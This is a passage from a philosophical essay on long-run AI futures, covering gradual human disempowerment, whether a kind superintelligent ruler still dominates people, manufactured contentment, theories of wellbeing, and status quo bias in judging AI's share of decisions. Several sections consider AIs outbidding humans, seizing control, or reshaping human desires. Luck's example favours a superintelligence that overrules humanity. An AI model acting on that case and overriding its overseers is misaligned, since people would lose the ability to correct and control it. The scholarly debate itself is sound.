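This comfortable stage might not last. AIs could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford them. If human income grew by 3% a year while the price of energy rose by 10%, the amount of energy people could buy would halve in under 11 years. Food could become a luxury even if entertainment remained almost free. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans needed.

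Nesov is more optimistic partly because he imagines AIs that are coordinated enough to decide on a policy and stick to it. In the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be nobody able to make such a decision. Each AI could care slightly about humans and still buy the energy humans needed, because otherwise a competitor would buy it. The danger would be greatest while Earth was still a large part of the AIs' economy. If people kept secure rights to land and energy until AIs had spread into space, supporting them would be a much smaller burden.

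*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to revolts or bans that stop AI development. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that AI surveillance could help governments predict and prevent unrest. But people might act before such systems are in place.

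### Is a kind ruler still a problem?

Even if the AIs treat people well forever, some philosophers would still object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone, although he has the legal right to whip them whenever he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to accept.

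The republican tradition in political philosophy instead defines freedom as non-domination. Philip Pettit, its leading contemporary defender, says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people understand them.

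Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He considers ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their benefit, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might consult them before acting, but they would also need a way to stop it if they disagreed. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, whereas a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power.

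The AI's designers might also guarantee that it would never want to harm people. Sparrow replies that people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them should it ever want to, so its design would have to make that wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and warns that permanently setting its motives could also lock in a mistaken idea of what people need.

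Domination can also change how people behave. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that humans would try to please a superintelligence, as dogs and cats please their owners, because their survival would depend on its goodwill. Even if they never felt afraid, they would know that they lived as they did only because the superintelligence allowed it.

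The usual remedies for domination might not work against AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) uses the example of independent central banks, which are compatible with non-domination partly because legislators can understand what they do and change their mandates. People can reform an institution that dominates them, but if an AI dominates them because it is so much more capable, changing the rules will not close that gap, and a formal power to overrule the AI would mean little if nobody could use it in practice.

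Nesov describes the same relationship much more favourably. People obey the laws of physics in every detail, but nobody thinks physics coerces them. In his view, a superintelligence could likewise shape the whole world and still leave people's decisions their own. A republican would answer that a superintelligence could change its mind, whereas the laws of physics limit what people can do without making them dependent on another's will.

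Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in people's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. If domination is always a reason to wish that the dominator didn't exist, then people should hope that God doesn't exist, even if he would never do anything wrong. Many people who value freedom would reject that conclusion.

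Luck also compares two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one, a friendly superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humanity goes ahead. In the other, the superintelligence can overrule people and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although people in it are less free. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, provided someone would still stop them when that is the right thing to do.

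This shows that freedom from domination can be worth giving up, but it doesn't show that giving it up involves no loss. Sparrow himself accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. They disagree mainly about how large the loss is, and neither gives a way to measure it.

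Human societies don't eliminate domination either. A public strong enough to control its government could turn that government against any individual, so some domination might exist even in the Abundant Liberal World. But people there can form new majorities, persuade each other and change the law. In the Protected Minority, no coalition of humans could ever be large enough to change the law.

Luck's other example is parenthood. Parents have great power over their children, and removing all of it would deprive children of care and intimacy. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children. But parents' power is easier to justify because it helps children become adults who no longer need it. AIs could similarly let humans grow into equals, with enough resources to defend their own choices. That would answer much of Sparrow's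 objection, but humanity would then no longer be permanently disempowered.

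## Does the approval of its inhabitants settle whether a future is good?

The people of the Protected Minority might resent their loss of power, but nobody in the Contented Population resents anything, because someone or something has shaped people's desires to fit the lives they lead. If asked whether their world was good, they would sincerely say yes, and so would their descendants a million years later.

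### Who else could judge?

The simplest reason to let the inhabitants' approval settle the question is that nobody else seems entitled to overrule it, since they are the ones who live in that world. Missionaries and colonial governments have often felt sure that they knew what was good for others, and have done great harm as a result. The easygoing liberalism that Forethought describes rests on a similar idea that people should get to live the lives they want, whatever those are.

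A deeper reason comes from the philosopher Peter Railton's "resonance requirement", which holds that what is good for someone must be connected to what that person values. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites this requirement in support of desire-based theories. If a life of adventure would not appeal at all to the contented people, it is hard to see how it could be good for them.

We can't discount the inhabitants' approval just because their desires came from outside. Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language, so everyone's desires have causes beyond their control. Evolution didn't select human desires for making us happy, whereas a designer might at least have meant well.

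The main argument against treating approval as decisive is that it can be manufactured. How much this matters depends on whether approval is a sign that a life is good or part of what makes it good.

If people's approval of their lives is a sign that those lives are good, manufacturing it destroys its value as evidence. Suppose that in an ordinary society 95% of people with good lives approve of them, and so do 20% of people with bad lives. Someone who is 50% sure that a stranger's life is good, and then learns that she approves of it, should become about 83% sure. Now suppose designers have made 99.9% of people approve of their lives, whether those lives are good or bad. Learning that she approves should then leave the estimate at 50%.

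If approval is part of what makes a life good, manufacturing approval creates something valuable. A critic who disagrees has to reject that theory of a good life, because arguing that manufactured approval is poor evidence of a good life doesn't answer it.

Contentment can also make a mediocre world permanent. Forethought compares our hopes for the future to the hedonic treadmill, on which people who get what they longed for soon decide they need more. This is frustrating, but it gives a society a reason to keep looking for improvements. Forethought warns that people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". This would remove one of their main reasons for changing things.

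A mild version of the problem could arrive much sooner. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems can persuade people and change their choices as well as respond to them. Such a system might become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce", so people's choices would no longer be independent evidence of what is good for them.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

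Philosophers worried about manufactured contentment long before anyone could engineer a mind. People form adaptive preferences in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can't have more. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* gives these preferences as a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing.

The political theorist Jon Elster took his main example of adaptive preferences from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* summarises Elster's charge that such preferences are not autonomous. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, not because he has reconsidered them, and he makes up the reason afterwards. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

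The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who have learned to expect very little. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* describes this as self-abnegation rather than sour grapes. Sen wrote of people in lasting poverty who take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were an especially deprived group, but hardly any of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, while nearly half of the widowers did.

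Nussbaum (2001) concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are "bad bases for social policy". She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that people should have a real opportunity to do or be. People throughout history have preferred to deny many of these to women.

These objections apply differently to the Contented Population. Elster's objection is about how people came to have their desires, so it applies even if they are rich and healthy. But the fox once wanted the grapes, whereas people designed from birth never wanted anything other than what they have. Sen and Nussbaum's objection depends on what people lack. A healthy, educated and sociable population would do well on most of Nussbaum's list, but might fail on two items: the ability to form and revise one's own plan of life, and control over one's political surroundings.

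A defender of desire-based theories can reply that most deprived people don't prefer deprivation. They make the best of bad options and would take better ones if they could, so their situation is bad by the standard of their own deeper preferences. This is plausible for many of Sen's cases, but it doesn't apply to the Contented Population, whose designers have made sure that people would turn better options down.

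Breakey also notes that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. Someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love chess more than football has adapted to circumstances, and it would be insulting to say that their enjoyment of chess doesn't count.

### A dystopia that people want

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls some dystopias "desired dystopias" because their own people want them. They still count as dystopias because they contain little or nothing of value.

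The EA Forum's entry on dystopia uses a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander to illustrate a dystopia that nobody wants. One rule requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and a second requires everyone to unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. A bad system can therefore last without its inhabitants' approval, even when all of them oppose it.

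One example of a desired dystopia is Bostrom's advanced economy in which machines that feel nothing have replaced people. The machines might lack feelings because computers can't be conscious, or because competition favours minds that simply store their goals rather than minds that feel pleasure and pain. They might still insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living. On many theories their approval wouldn't matter, because nobody would exist whose life could go well.

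Ord's examples in the book include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some important kind of harm. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he accepts that an existential catastrophe need not be bad for anyone alive when it happens.

Calling the Contented Population a desired dystopia assumes that its people's lives contain little of value, which is the point in dispute. According to the EA Forum's entry, whether the label applies depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian might even apply it to a permanent world in which everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries.

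### Three theories of wellbeing

Forethought distinguishes three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

- **Hedonism:** wellbeing consists of positive conscious experiences and the absence of negative ones.
- **Preference satisfaction:** wellbeing consists of getting what you want.
- **Objective-list theories:** wellbeing also includes things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which are good for people whether or not they want them.

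Today these theories mostly lead to the same choices. If a doctor cures a child who then goes to school and makes friends, the child feels better, gets more of what she wants, and gains knowledge and friendship. Health, money and education are useful for almost any purpose, and most people enjoy the goods on the usual objective lists.

Forethought regards the link between pleasure, satisfied desire and achievement as an accident of our world. Engineers who could design minds could vary each one separately. They might give people bliss without friendship, or satisfy every desire of someone who felt almost nothing.

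The description of the Contented Population leaves open which of these they have done. In each of the three versions below, everyone approves of their life.

| Version | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blissful:** intense pleasure, but no friendships, knowledge or projects | Excellent | Excellent | Very poor |
| **Placid:** few desires, all satisfied, and little feeling of any kind | Close to worthless | Excellent, if the share of desires satisfied is what counts | Very poor |
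| **Busy:** friendship, art and learning, moderate pleasure, and an implanted wish never to question the rulers | Good, but far below Blissful | Excellent | Good, apart from the missing autonomy |

Only preference satisfaction gives the same verdict as the inhabitants in every row. For a hedonist, their approval is irrelevant. If hedonism is true, the friendships and art of the Busy version could be a huge waste of resources that might have produced bliss.

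Preference satisfaction also needs a rule for adding up desires. Suppose someone has ten desires and has satisfied six. Engineers could satisfy the other four or delete them, and either way she would have everything she wanted. If the share of satisfied desires is what matters, deletion is just as good and probably easier. If the number matters, satisfying the four is better, but giving her a thousand trivial new desires that are sure to be satisfied, such as wanting each Tuesday to follow a Monday, would be better still.

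The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar case to argue against measuring how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires. He imagined a drug, free and in unlimited supply, that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning. An addict would satisfy thousands of strong desires, yet few of us would want to be addicted. Parfit suggested counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. This resolves the drug case, but engineers could shape those preferences too.

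Another fix is to count only what a person would want if they were well informed. *AI Wellbeing* gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know they are allergic to cherries. This works when a desire rests on a factual mistake, but the contented people may not be mistaken about the facts.

Objective-list theories explain most directly why the Blissful and Placid versions seem empty, but they conflict with the resonance requirement, and someone has to decide what goes on the list. They also need a rule for how much a missing item matters. Ruan's theory, which defines value by people's lasting capabilities to flourish, is "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", meaning that below a certain level of one good, more of another can't make up for the shortfall. If agency has such a threshold, no amount of art or friendship could make the Busy version good. If the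 goods simply add up, the Busy version might be a very good world with one serious defect.

### Does purpose survive when nothing needs doing?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a future in which humanity has developed superintelligence safely, governs it well and makes good use of the wealth and technology it brings. People's efforts are then no longer needed for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality".

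Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation, and he cites historical precedents. Deep redundancy also affects what people do for themselves. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny machines could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if AI could edit new skills into their brains.

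Bostrom thinks several kinds of value could remain. The most obvious is pleasure. Another is rich experience, such as minds far more perceptive than ours could have when appreciating beauty or scientific truth. People could also do things for their own sake. He doesn't think all such goods lose their value with repetition, since a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one on your 100th. AI could provide artificial purpose by setting challenges that call on people's full abilities. Traditions and relationships could also give people tasks no machine could do for them, such as honouring a grandmother who wanted her own descendants to remember her.

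Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, offers answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Technology could supply the feeling of meaning as easily as the feeling of bliss, so the worry is that those feelings would be mistaken. Someone who insists on the possibility of failure can climb Everest without help, just as climbers today choose not to take a helicopter. If the climber also insists on making a difference, another person could pledge to be sad unless the climber succeeds, which would give the climber a real reason to do it. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and thinks a sporting event that a whole community cares about would be more natural.

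Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists knew exactly how genes and training determined strength, a computer could predict every weightlifter's results years in advance. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor could win by buying the best one. Religion might lose its point if superintelligence worked out which faith, if any, was true. Alexander prefers the idea, which Bostrom mentions only briefly, of zones where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls really dies. This raises the question of whether anyone should rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse and changes their mind.

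Hammerton questions the theory behind Bostrom's optimism. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which fully redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and develops his own theory of meaning that allows for this. Hammerton answers that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in wonderful experiences, and that without this we can't tell whether the trade is worth it.

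Someone who suffers from deep redundancy could also ask an engineer to remove their wish for a purpose. If pleasure or satisfied desire is all that matters, this solves the problem completely, and Bostrom's search for tasks that only humans can do is unnecessary. Readers who feel that removing the wish would be a defeat already believe that some desires are worth keeping even when they are hard to satisfy.

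### Does it matter how the world came about?

So far we have judged the Contented Population only by what life in it is like. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that justice also depends on the past. He contrasted end-state principles, which judge a distribution by its overall pattern, such as how equal it is, with historical principles, which ask how people came to have what they have. (His term has nothing to do with end states in the sense of long-run conditions.)

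When we judge whether a prisoner's situation is just, we consider what the prisoner did, not merely how the situation compares with other people's. Nozick's theory of justice also considers history. It has three parts: people may acquire unowned things in certain ways, they may voluntarily transfer what they own, and victims of past injustice are owed a remedy. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If the original distribution was just and everyone paid willingly, Nozick sees no injustice in the new one, however unequal it is.

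Two Contented Populations could have different origins. In the first, people spent years discussing whether to change their desires, and every adult freely agreed to it. In the second, a small group carried out a coup and changed everyone's desires by force. Three hundred years later, the two worlds are identical in every detail, including their history books, which are false in the second world.

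If only present and future lives matter, the two worlds are now equally good. On a historical principle, the second rests on a wrong that nobody has put right. But it is hard to say what putting it right would involve. The victims are dead, their descendants want nothing, and most of those descendants would not have been born if the coup hadn't changed who had children with whom.

Consent has limits as well. The adults who agreed could consent for themselves, but not for children whose desires would be set before birth. Within about a century, everyone in the first world also has desires that other people chose. A fair process doesn't guarantee a good result either, since people could freely choose the Placid version and regret nothing.

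Forethought defines an outcome as a society's whole history, so these worlds can differ in value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill deliberately leaves open whether a great future requires a just process. The coup's effect on the world's value depends on how the calculation accounts for history. Suppose the world would be worth 0.95 if people had reached it fairly, on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1.

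- **A one-off cost.** The coup ruins 10 billion lives, but the world then supports 10 billion people at a time for a million years. If each lives for a century, that is 100 trillion lives, and the value falls only to about 0.9499.
- **A limit.** No future that began with such a wrong can be near-best, so its value must be below 0.9.
- **A lasting stain.** Every later life is worth half as much because of how the world began. The value falls to 0.475, and the future is no longer even mostly great.

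Many people who think history matters would find the first figure far too small, but under the third, an innocent person's happiness is worth less because of a crime committed a million years earlier.

### Tests that are harder to rig

If people's present approval proves little, we could instead ask them before anyone changes them. This test would rule out the coup, since its victims would have refused. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), which discusses technology that reads and alters brain activity, explains why an earlier self should not have an absolute veto. People sometimes want to be transformed. Someone who seeks relief from anxiety may later stop valuing the caution that came with it, and it isn't obvious that the anxious self was right. People also judge a change before they know what it is like. Most Europeans in 1700 would probably have rejected much of what we value about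 modern society. The test also can't be applied to people designed from birth, because they have no earlier self to ask.

Judging a change only by people's later preferences has the opposite fault, because almost any change could then look like a success. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to measure "reflective endorsement", or how much people still support the path their lives have taken, judged by their preferences at the end of the period. The result depends on when the period ends. If designers change people's desires gradually, endorsement may be low after one year and almost universal after 30, so the designers could pass the test by waiting.

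A stricter test would be to tell people everything, including who shaped their desires and why, give them time to think, and then ask whether they still approve. This would expose any regime that relied on ignorance. But designers could implant desires that people would still endorse after learning where they came from. The test could require undoing the manipulation first, which would restore the earlier character of someone whose desires were changed at 40, but someone designed from birth may have no earlier character to restore. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a related difficulty in training AI on people's moral judgements, which shift over time. An AI should follow only the legitimate shifts, and identifying them requires understanding what caused them. A test based on reflection therefore also depends on how people's desires were formed.

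We can test whether people are really free to leave without judging their desires. This freedom is the central feature of Nozick's framework of many voluntary communities. Elster made a similar point, that a preference is less likely to be sour grapes if the person could have had the alternative. To be really free to leave, people need somewhere to go, accurate information about it, and bodies and skills that would let them live there. The Enforced Dictatorship fails this test, but the Contented Population could easily pass it. Its members could be free to leave for a million years and all stay, but that would be no better evidence that their future is good than their approval was.

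We might learn more from a trial in which volunteers had their desires altered so that they could enjoy life elsewhere, spent some years there and then chose between the two lives. John Stuart Mill thought that people who had experienced two pleasures were the right judges of which was better, and *Yes, we can! But should we?* similarly recommends keeping disagreements between earlier and later judgements open to reconsideration. The changes would have to be reversible, which would also make a permanent mistake less likely. But someone would still have to decide which desires the volunteers should have when they made their final choice. If they preferred the outside world with one set of desires and the contented life with the other, both answers would be sincere, and the trial would not show which to believe.

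## Are unfamiliar futures judged unfairly because they differ from the present?

People who judge the Contented Population from outside have had their desires shaped too, by the world they grew up in. Some futures feel familiar to readers today and others feel alien, and this could easily affect which ones seem good. Part of the dislike of a world run by AIs, or of people with redesigned minds, may be a dislike of change.

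*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Someone who turns down a better job probably has the bias if she can give no good reason, such as the expense of moving house, and would have preferred that job if she already had it.

### Mugs, power cuts and a deadly disease

In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a questionnaire. They could then swap it for the other reward by raising a card. About half of the students should have received the reward they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had.

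Bostrom and Ord don't regard this as clear evidence of a mistake, because the students may have become fond of their mugs, which isn't irrational. A study of electricity customers in California is harder to explain this way, because people don't usually become fond of an unreliable supply. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both groups chose between the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper and less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. The two groups may have had different needs, but Bostrom and Ord rely on a large body of similar studies, some of which ruled out explanations such as the cost of switching.

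One likely cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined that a disease was about to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600. The first was chosen by 72% of people. Another group was given the same choice, described by the number of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

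The same could happen with descriptions of the Protected Minority. "Humanity gains a whole galaxy" and "humanity loses all but one of 4 billion galaxies" can describe the same future. If people react as they did in the disease example, they will want to accept that future when they read the first wording and gamble for something better when they read the second.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about whether to raise human intelligence by safe genetic means. Many critics thought the results would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether lowering human intelligence would be good instead. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that today's level is better than any level slightly above or below it.

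We can plot intelligence on the horizontal axis of a graph and how good its consequences are on the vertical axis. The curve may have a few peaks, but at most points a small change in one direction would be an improvement. It would be a surprising coincidence if the current level of intelligence were at a peak. People who oppose both raising and lowering intelligence should therefore explain why, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

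In its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying this test to itself. It worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, and wondered whether people should then undo some of the last century's gains in life expectancy. It replied that it would not want shorter lives but did not consider the present length ideal either, and did not pursue the subject. Bostrom and Ord think it should have given readers an argument. Anyone who objects to the extremely long lives in the Protected Minority, but would not want to die sooner than people do now, should give one too.

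Some critics pass this test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be more open to whatever child they get. He seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits, so he doesn't have to defend the present level of influence. A critic of the Contented Population could similarly argue that parents and schools already shape children's desires too much, and so consistently oppose a world in which designers shape all of them.

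### Good reasons to stay put

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to explain why both directions might be worse.

Evolution may already have found the best value for a trait. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed a ratio that worked badly. This argument is weaker where conditions have changed. For example, a taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but harms them when food is plentiful. Evolution also favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it makes anyone happy.

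A change can also be too expensive or disruptive to be worth making. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) separates this reason from mere attachment to the status quo by imagining a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or disruption, giving every driver new signs and new memories. Few people would then see any reason to prefer driving on the left. The difficulty of a transition matters much less for an end state than for a tax reform, because the transition happens once and even a century of disruption is only 0.01% of a million years.

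The third reason is risk. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour the present, since a change could also turn out far better than expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine our distant ancestors, the australopithecines, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The australopithecines could not have foreseen literature, music or jokes. Risk is a reason to avoid a change only if the possible harms outweigh the possible benefits when both are weighted by probability.

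The last reason comes from person-affecting views, which hold that we have no reason to create new people just because their lives would be better. Radically altering an adult's mind might even replace that person with someone else. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord have a second test that takes these reasons into account. It uses a story with four steps:

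1. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly reduce everyone's intelligence. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount. People should surely use the therapy.
2. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident.
3. They could prevent this by putting more poison in the water. That would be absurd.
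4. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy in a world that never had any poison. If the rise in intelligence is good in the story, there is a strong case for bringing it about in the real world too.

The story works because "status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody acts. In the first step, people have to act to keep their intelligence at its present level. In the third step, they would have to act again to keep it there, this time by adding more poison, which seems ridiculous. Anyone who decides against adding the poison has already considered the drawbacks and risks of becoming more intelligent, so there is no need to argue about each one separately.

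Neither test always favours change. Making everyone four inches taller would have few benefits, and people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings. If people had been taking growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall disappeared, they might sensibly stop taking it rather than grow taller. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people should stay the height they are.

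### How many decisions should AI make?

Bostrom and Ord wrote about human enhancement, and this application to AI is not theirs. Suppose AI systems make 10% of society's important decisions today, and someone thinks 20% would be worse. If she also thinks 5% would be better, she passes the reversal test. If she thinks 5% would be worse too, she needs to explain why 10% is better than both.

She can't appeal to evolution to defend the current share of decisions made by AI, because nothing has selected that share, and it may be changing quickly. If she thought the share was about right at 2%, and thinks so again at 10%, her ideal has moved with the world, as we would expect if she had status quo bias. But the change may be justified, since the best share could have risen as AI became more reliable. To check, she could ask what share she would now want if AI had improved just as much but still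 made only 2% of decisions.

The status quo could mean either the present state of the world or the course it is already on. In the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI's share of decisions rises without anyone choosing this. Keeping the share at today's level, say 10%, would require laws and people to enforce them, while doing nothing would lead to a world unlike any before it. Status quo bias could therefore lead someone to favor either intervening to preserve today's level or letting events take their course.

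For the double reversal test, suppose that a chip shortage is about to reduce the share of decisions made by AI from 10% to 8%. The government keeps it at 10% by letting the remaining systems make some decisions that it had reserved for people. When the shortage ends, the share will rise to 12% unless the government takes those decisions back. Anyone who would let AI keep making them has a reason to support a 12% share even without a shortage.

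But taking the powers back would not be absurd in the way that poisoning the water would be. People often think that emergency powers should end with the emergency. The original story is so persuasive partly because hardly anyone wants to be less intelligent. Many people, however, would be glad if AI made fewer decisions, and for them the double reversal test only confirms what they already believed.

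### Large, permanent and tangled changes

In the Protected Minority, AI makes nearly all the decisions about where civilisation goes. Raising AI's share of these decisions from 10% to almost 100% would be an enormous change, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the reversal test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to include the best value. If the best share is 40%, someone can welcome a rise from 10% to 11% and still reject the Protected Minority.

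People may also reach a point where they can't reverse their decisions. Suppose that giving AI more power has a 90% chance of making the future better by 10 units and a 10% chance of making it worse by 200. The expected result is a loss of 11 units. If people could notice the problem and reverse the change after losing only 10 units, the expected result would be a gain of 8. Someone with no status quo bias could therefore support the proposal as a reversible trial but reject it as a permanent arrangement.

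Bostrom and Ord offer their test only for features that can vary continuously. It doesn't cover features such as which religion a civilisation might permanently adopt, because different religions aren't larger or smaller amounts of the same thing.

The test can also mislead when features depend on each other. Imagine that AI makes few decisions and people supervise it poorly. Letting AI decide more would lead to more undetected mistakes, while improving supervision alone would be expensive and achieve little. Doing both might be a great improvement. Someone who considered each change separately would rightly reject both and never find the better world. They could also accept a hundred small transfers of power that each seem harmless but together leave people with no control.

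Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, agrees that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. He also thinks they need to be clearer about the burden of proof it creates, and that they overlook one way to meet it. It is easy to demand too much justification. An experienced nurse may be correct that a ward has the right number of beds but unable to say why. Her failure to explain is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show that more beds would be better.

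### Is it wrong to favour what already exists?

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Nebel says customers protested because they wanted to keep the old drink, not because they disliked the new one. Economists usually call this kind of preference irrational, but Nebel thinks many of them can't justify the charge, because they believe that reasons come only from what a person wants. A customer who knows all the facts, thinks clearly and still wants the old drink has made no mistake by that standard.

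Nebel's own defence relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with something equally good or better. Someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Job still has good reason to regret losing his first family.

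If Cohen is right, many people who oppose change in both directions can pass the reversal test, because a large rise or fall in human intelligence, for example, might damage valuable existing ways of life. Nebel thinks this defends them only partly, since the benefits of a change could still outweigh the loss. He adds that people may use Cohen's principle as a rationalisation, and that it does not support preserving injustice.

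*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, replies that Cohen has turned status quo bias into a theory. Since people have the bias, they would find his principle attractive whether or not it was true. This is a good reason to be cautious, but people could also seem biased partly because they correctly see that the things they hold on to matter. That can't explain every case, however, since the electricity customers who kept their unreliable supply were not protecting anything precious.

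The post also presents a dilemma about how bad it is to replace someone. If replacing someone always loses a fixed amount of value, say 1,000 units, then parents should agree to swap their child for one who would be happier by 1,500 units, which is the kind of swap that Cohen's followers reject. Suppose instead that the loss continues for as long as the original person would have lived. We could replace someone who would have lived forever with a slightly happier person, replace that person a century later with someone happier still, and so on for an immense time. Each replacement would then make the world worse, even though the last people would be far happier than the first.

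Readers answered both parts in comments on the post. A moderate conservative can allow a replacement that brings a large enough benefit and reject only marginal improvements. And a person who lives forever may have much more happiness in total than someone who lives for a century, so the original world may really have been better.

### Which existing things, and for how long?

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) argues that Cohen's principle covers too much. Nobody has a reason to keep a pleasant sensation going when a more pleasant one is available, or to make a sandcastle last forever. The principle also protects a replacement as soon as it exists. Suppose that All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen loved, became a Christian rock record label. If the label had any value, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to preserve it and none to bring back the old college.

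Nebel prefers the view that we should preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake when continuing to exist is good for them. This clearly covers people, and perhaps works of art, friendships and ecosystems. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler instead thinks our reason to preserve the things we value comes from our attachment to them. Quigley (2024) develops this view in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* and considers the objection that we should try to overcome such attachments. Quigley answers that people who always look for something better may be less happy than people who can be content with what they have.

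On the "worthy successor" view, it could be good for AIs to replace humanity if the AIs' lives were better than ours. Cohen, Nebel and Scheffler could all object to replacing existing people with slightly happier beings, but none of their principles shows that this objection would outweigh an enormous gain.

The Protected Minority is a more complicated case. People, languages, paintings and friendships could all survive there, but humanity would lose self-government, which exists today and which many people value. Failing to reach the other 4 billion galaxies would be a missed gain rather than a loss, because nobody has ever had them. A conservative about value therefore has less reason to mind this than a utilitarian does. Someone could reject the Protected Minority because of the lost self-government and be fairly relaxed about the galaxies, or the other way round.

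Once AIs had built a valuable civilisation of their own, Cohen's principle would also give people a reason to preserve it, even if it had begun with a takeover. On Quigley's account, attachment to the old world would fade slowly and might be gone after a million years. Conservatism about value is therefore most useful as a reason for caution before the world enters an end state, since it doesn't give people who live there later a reason to want to leave.

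### The experience machine, forwards and backwards

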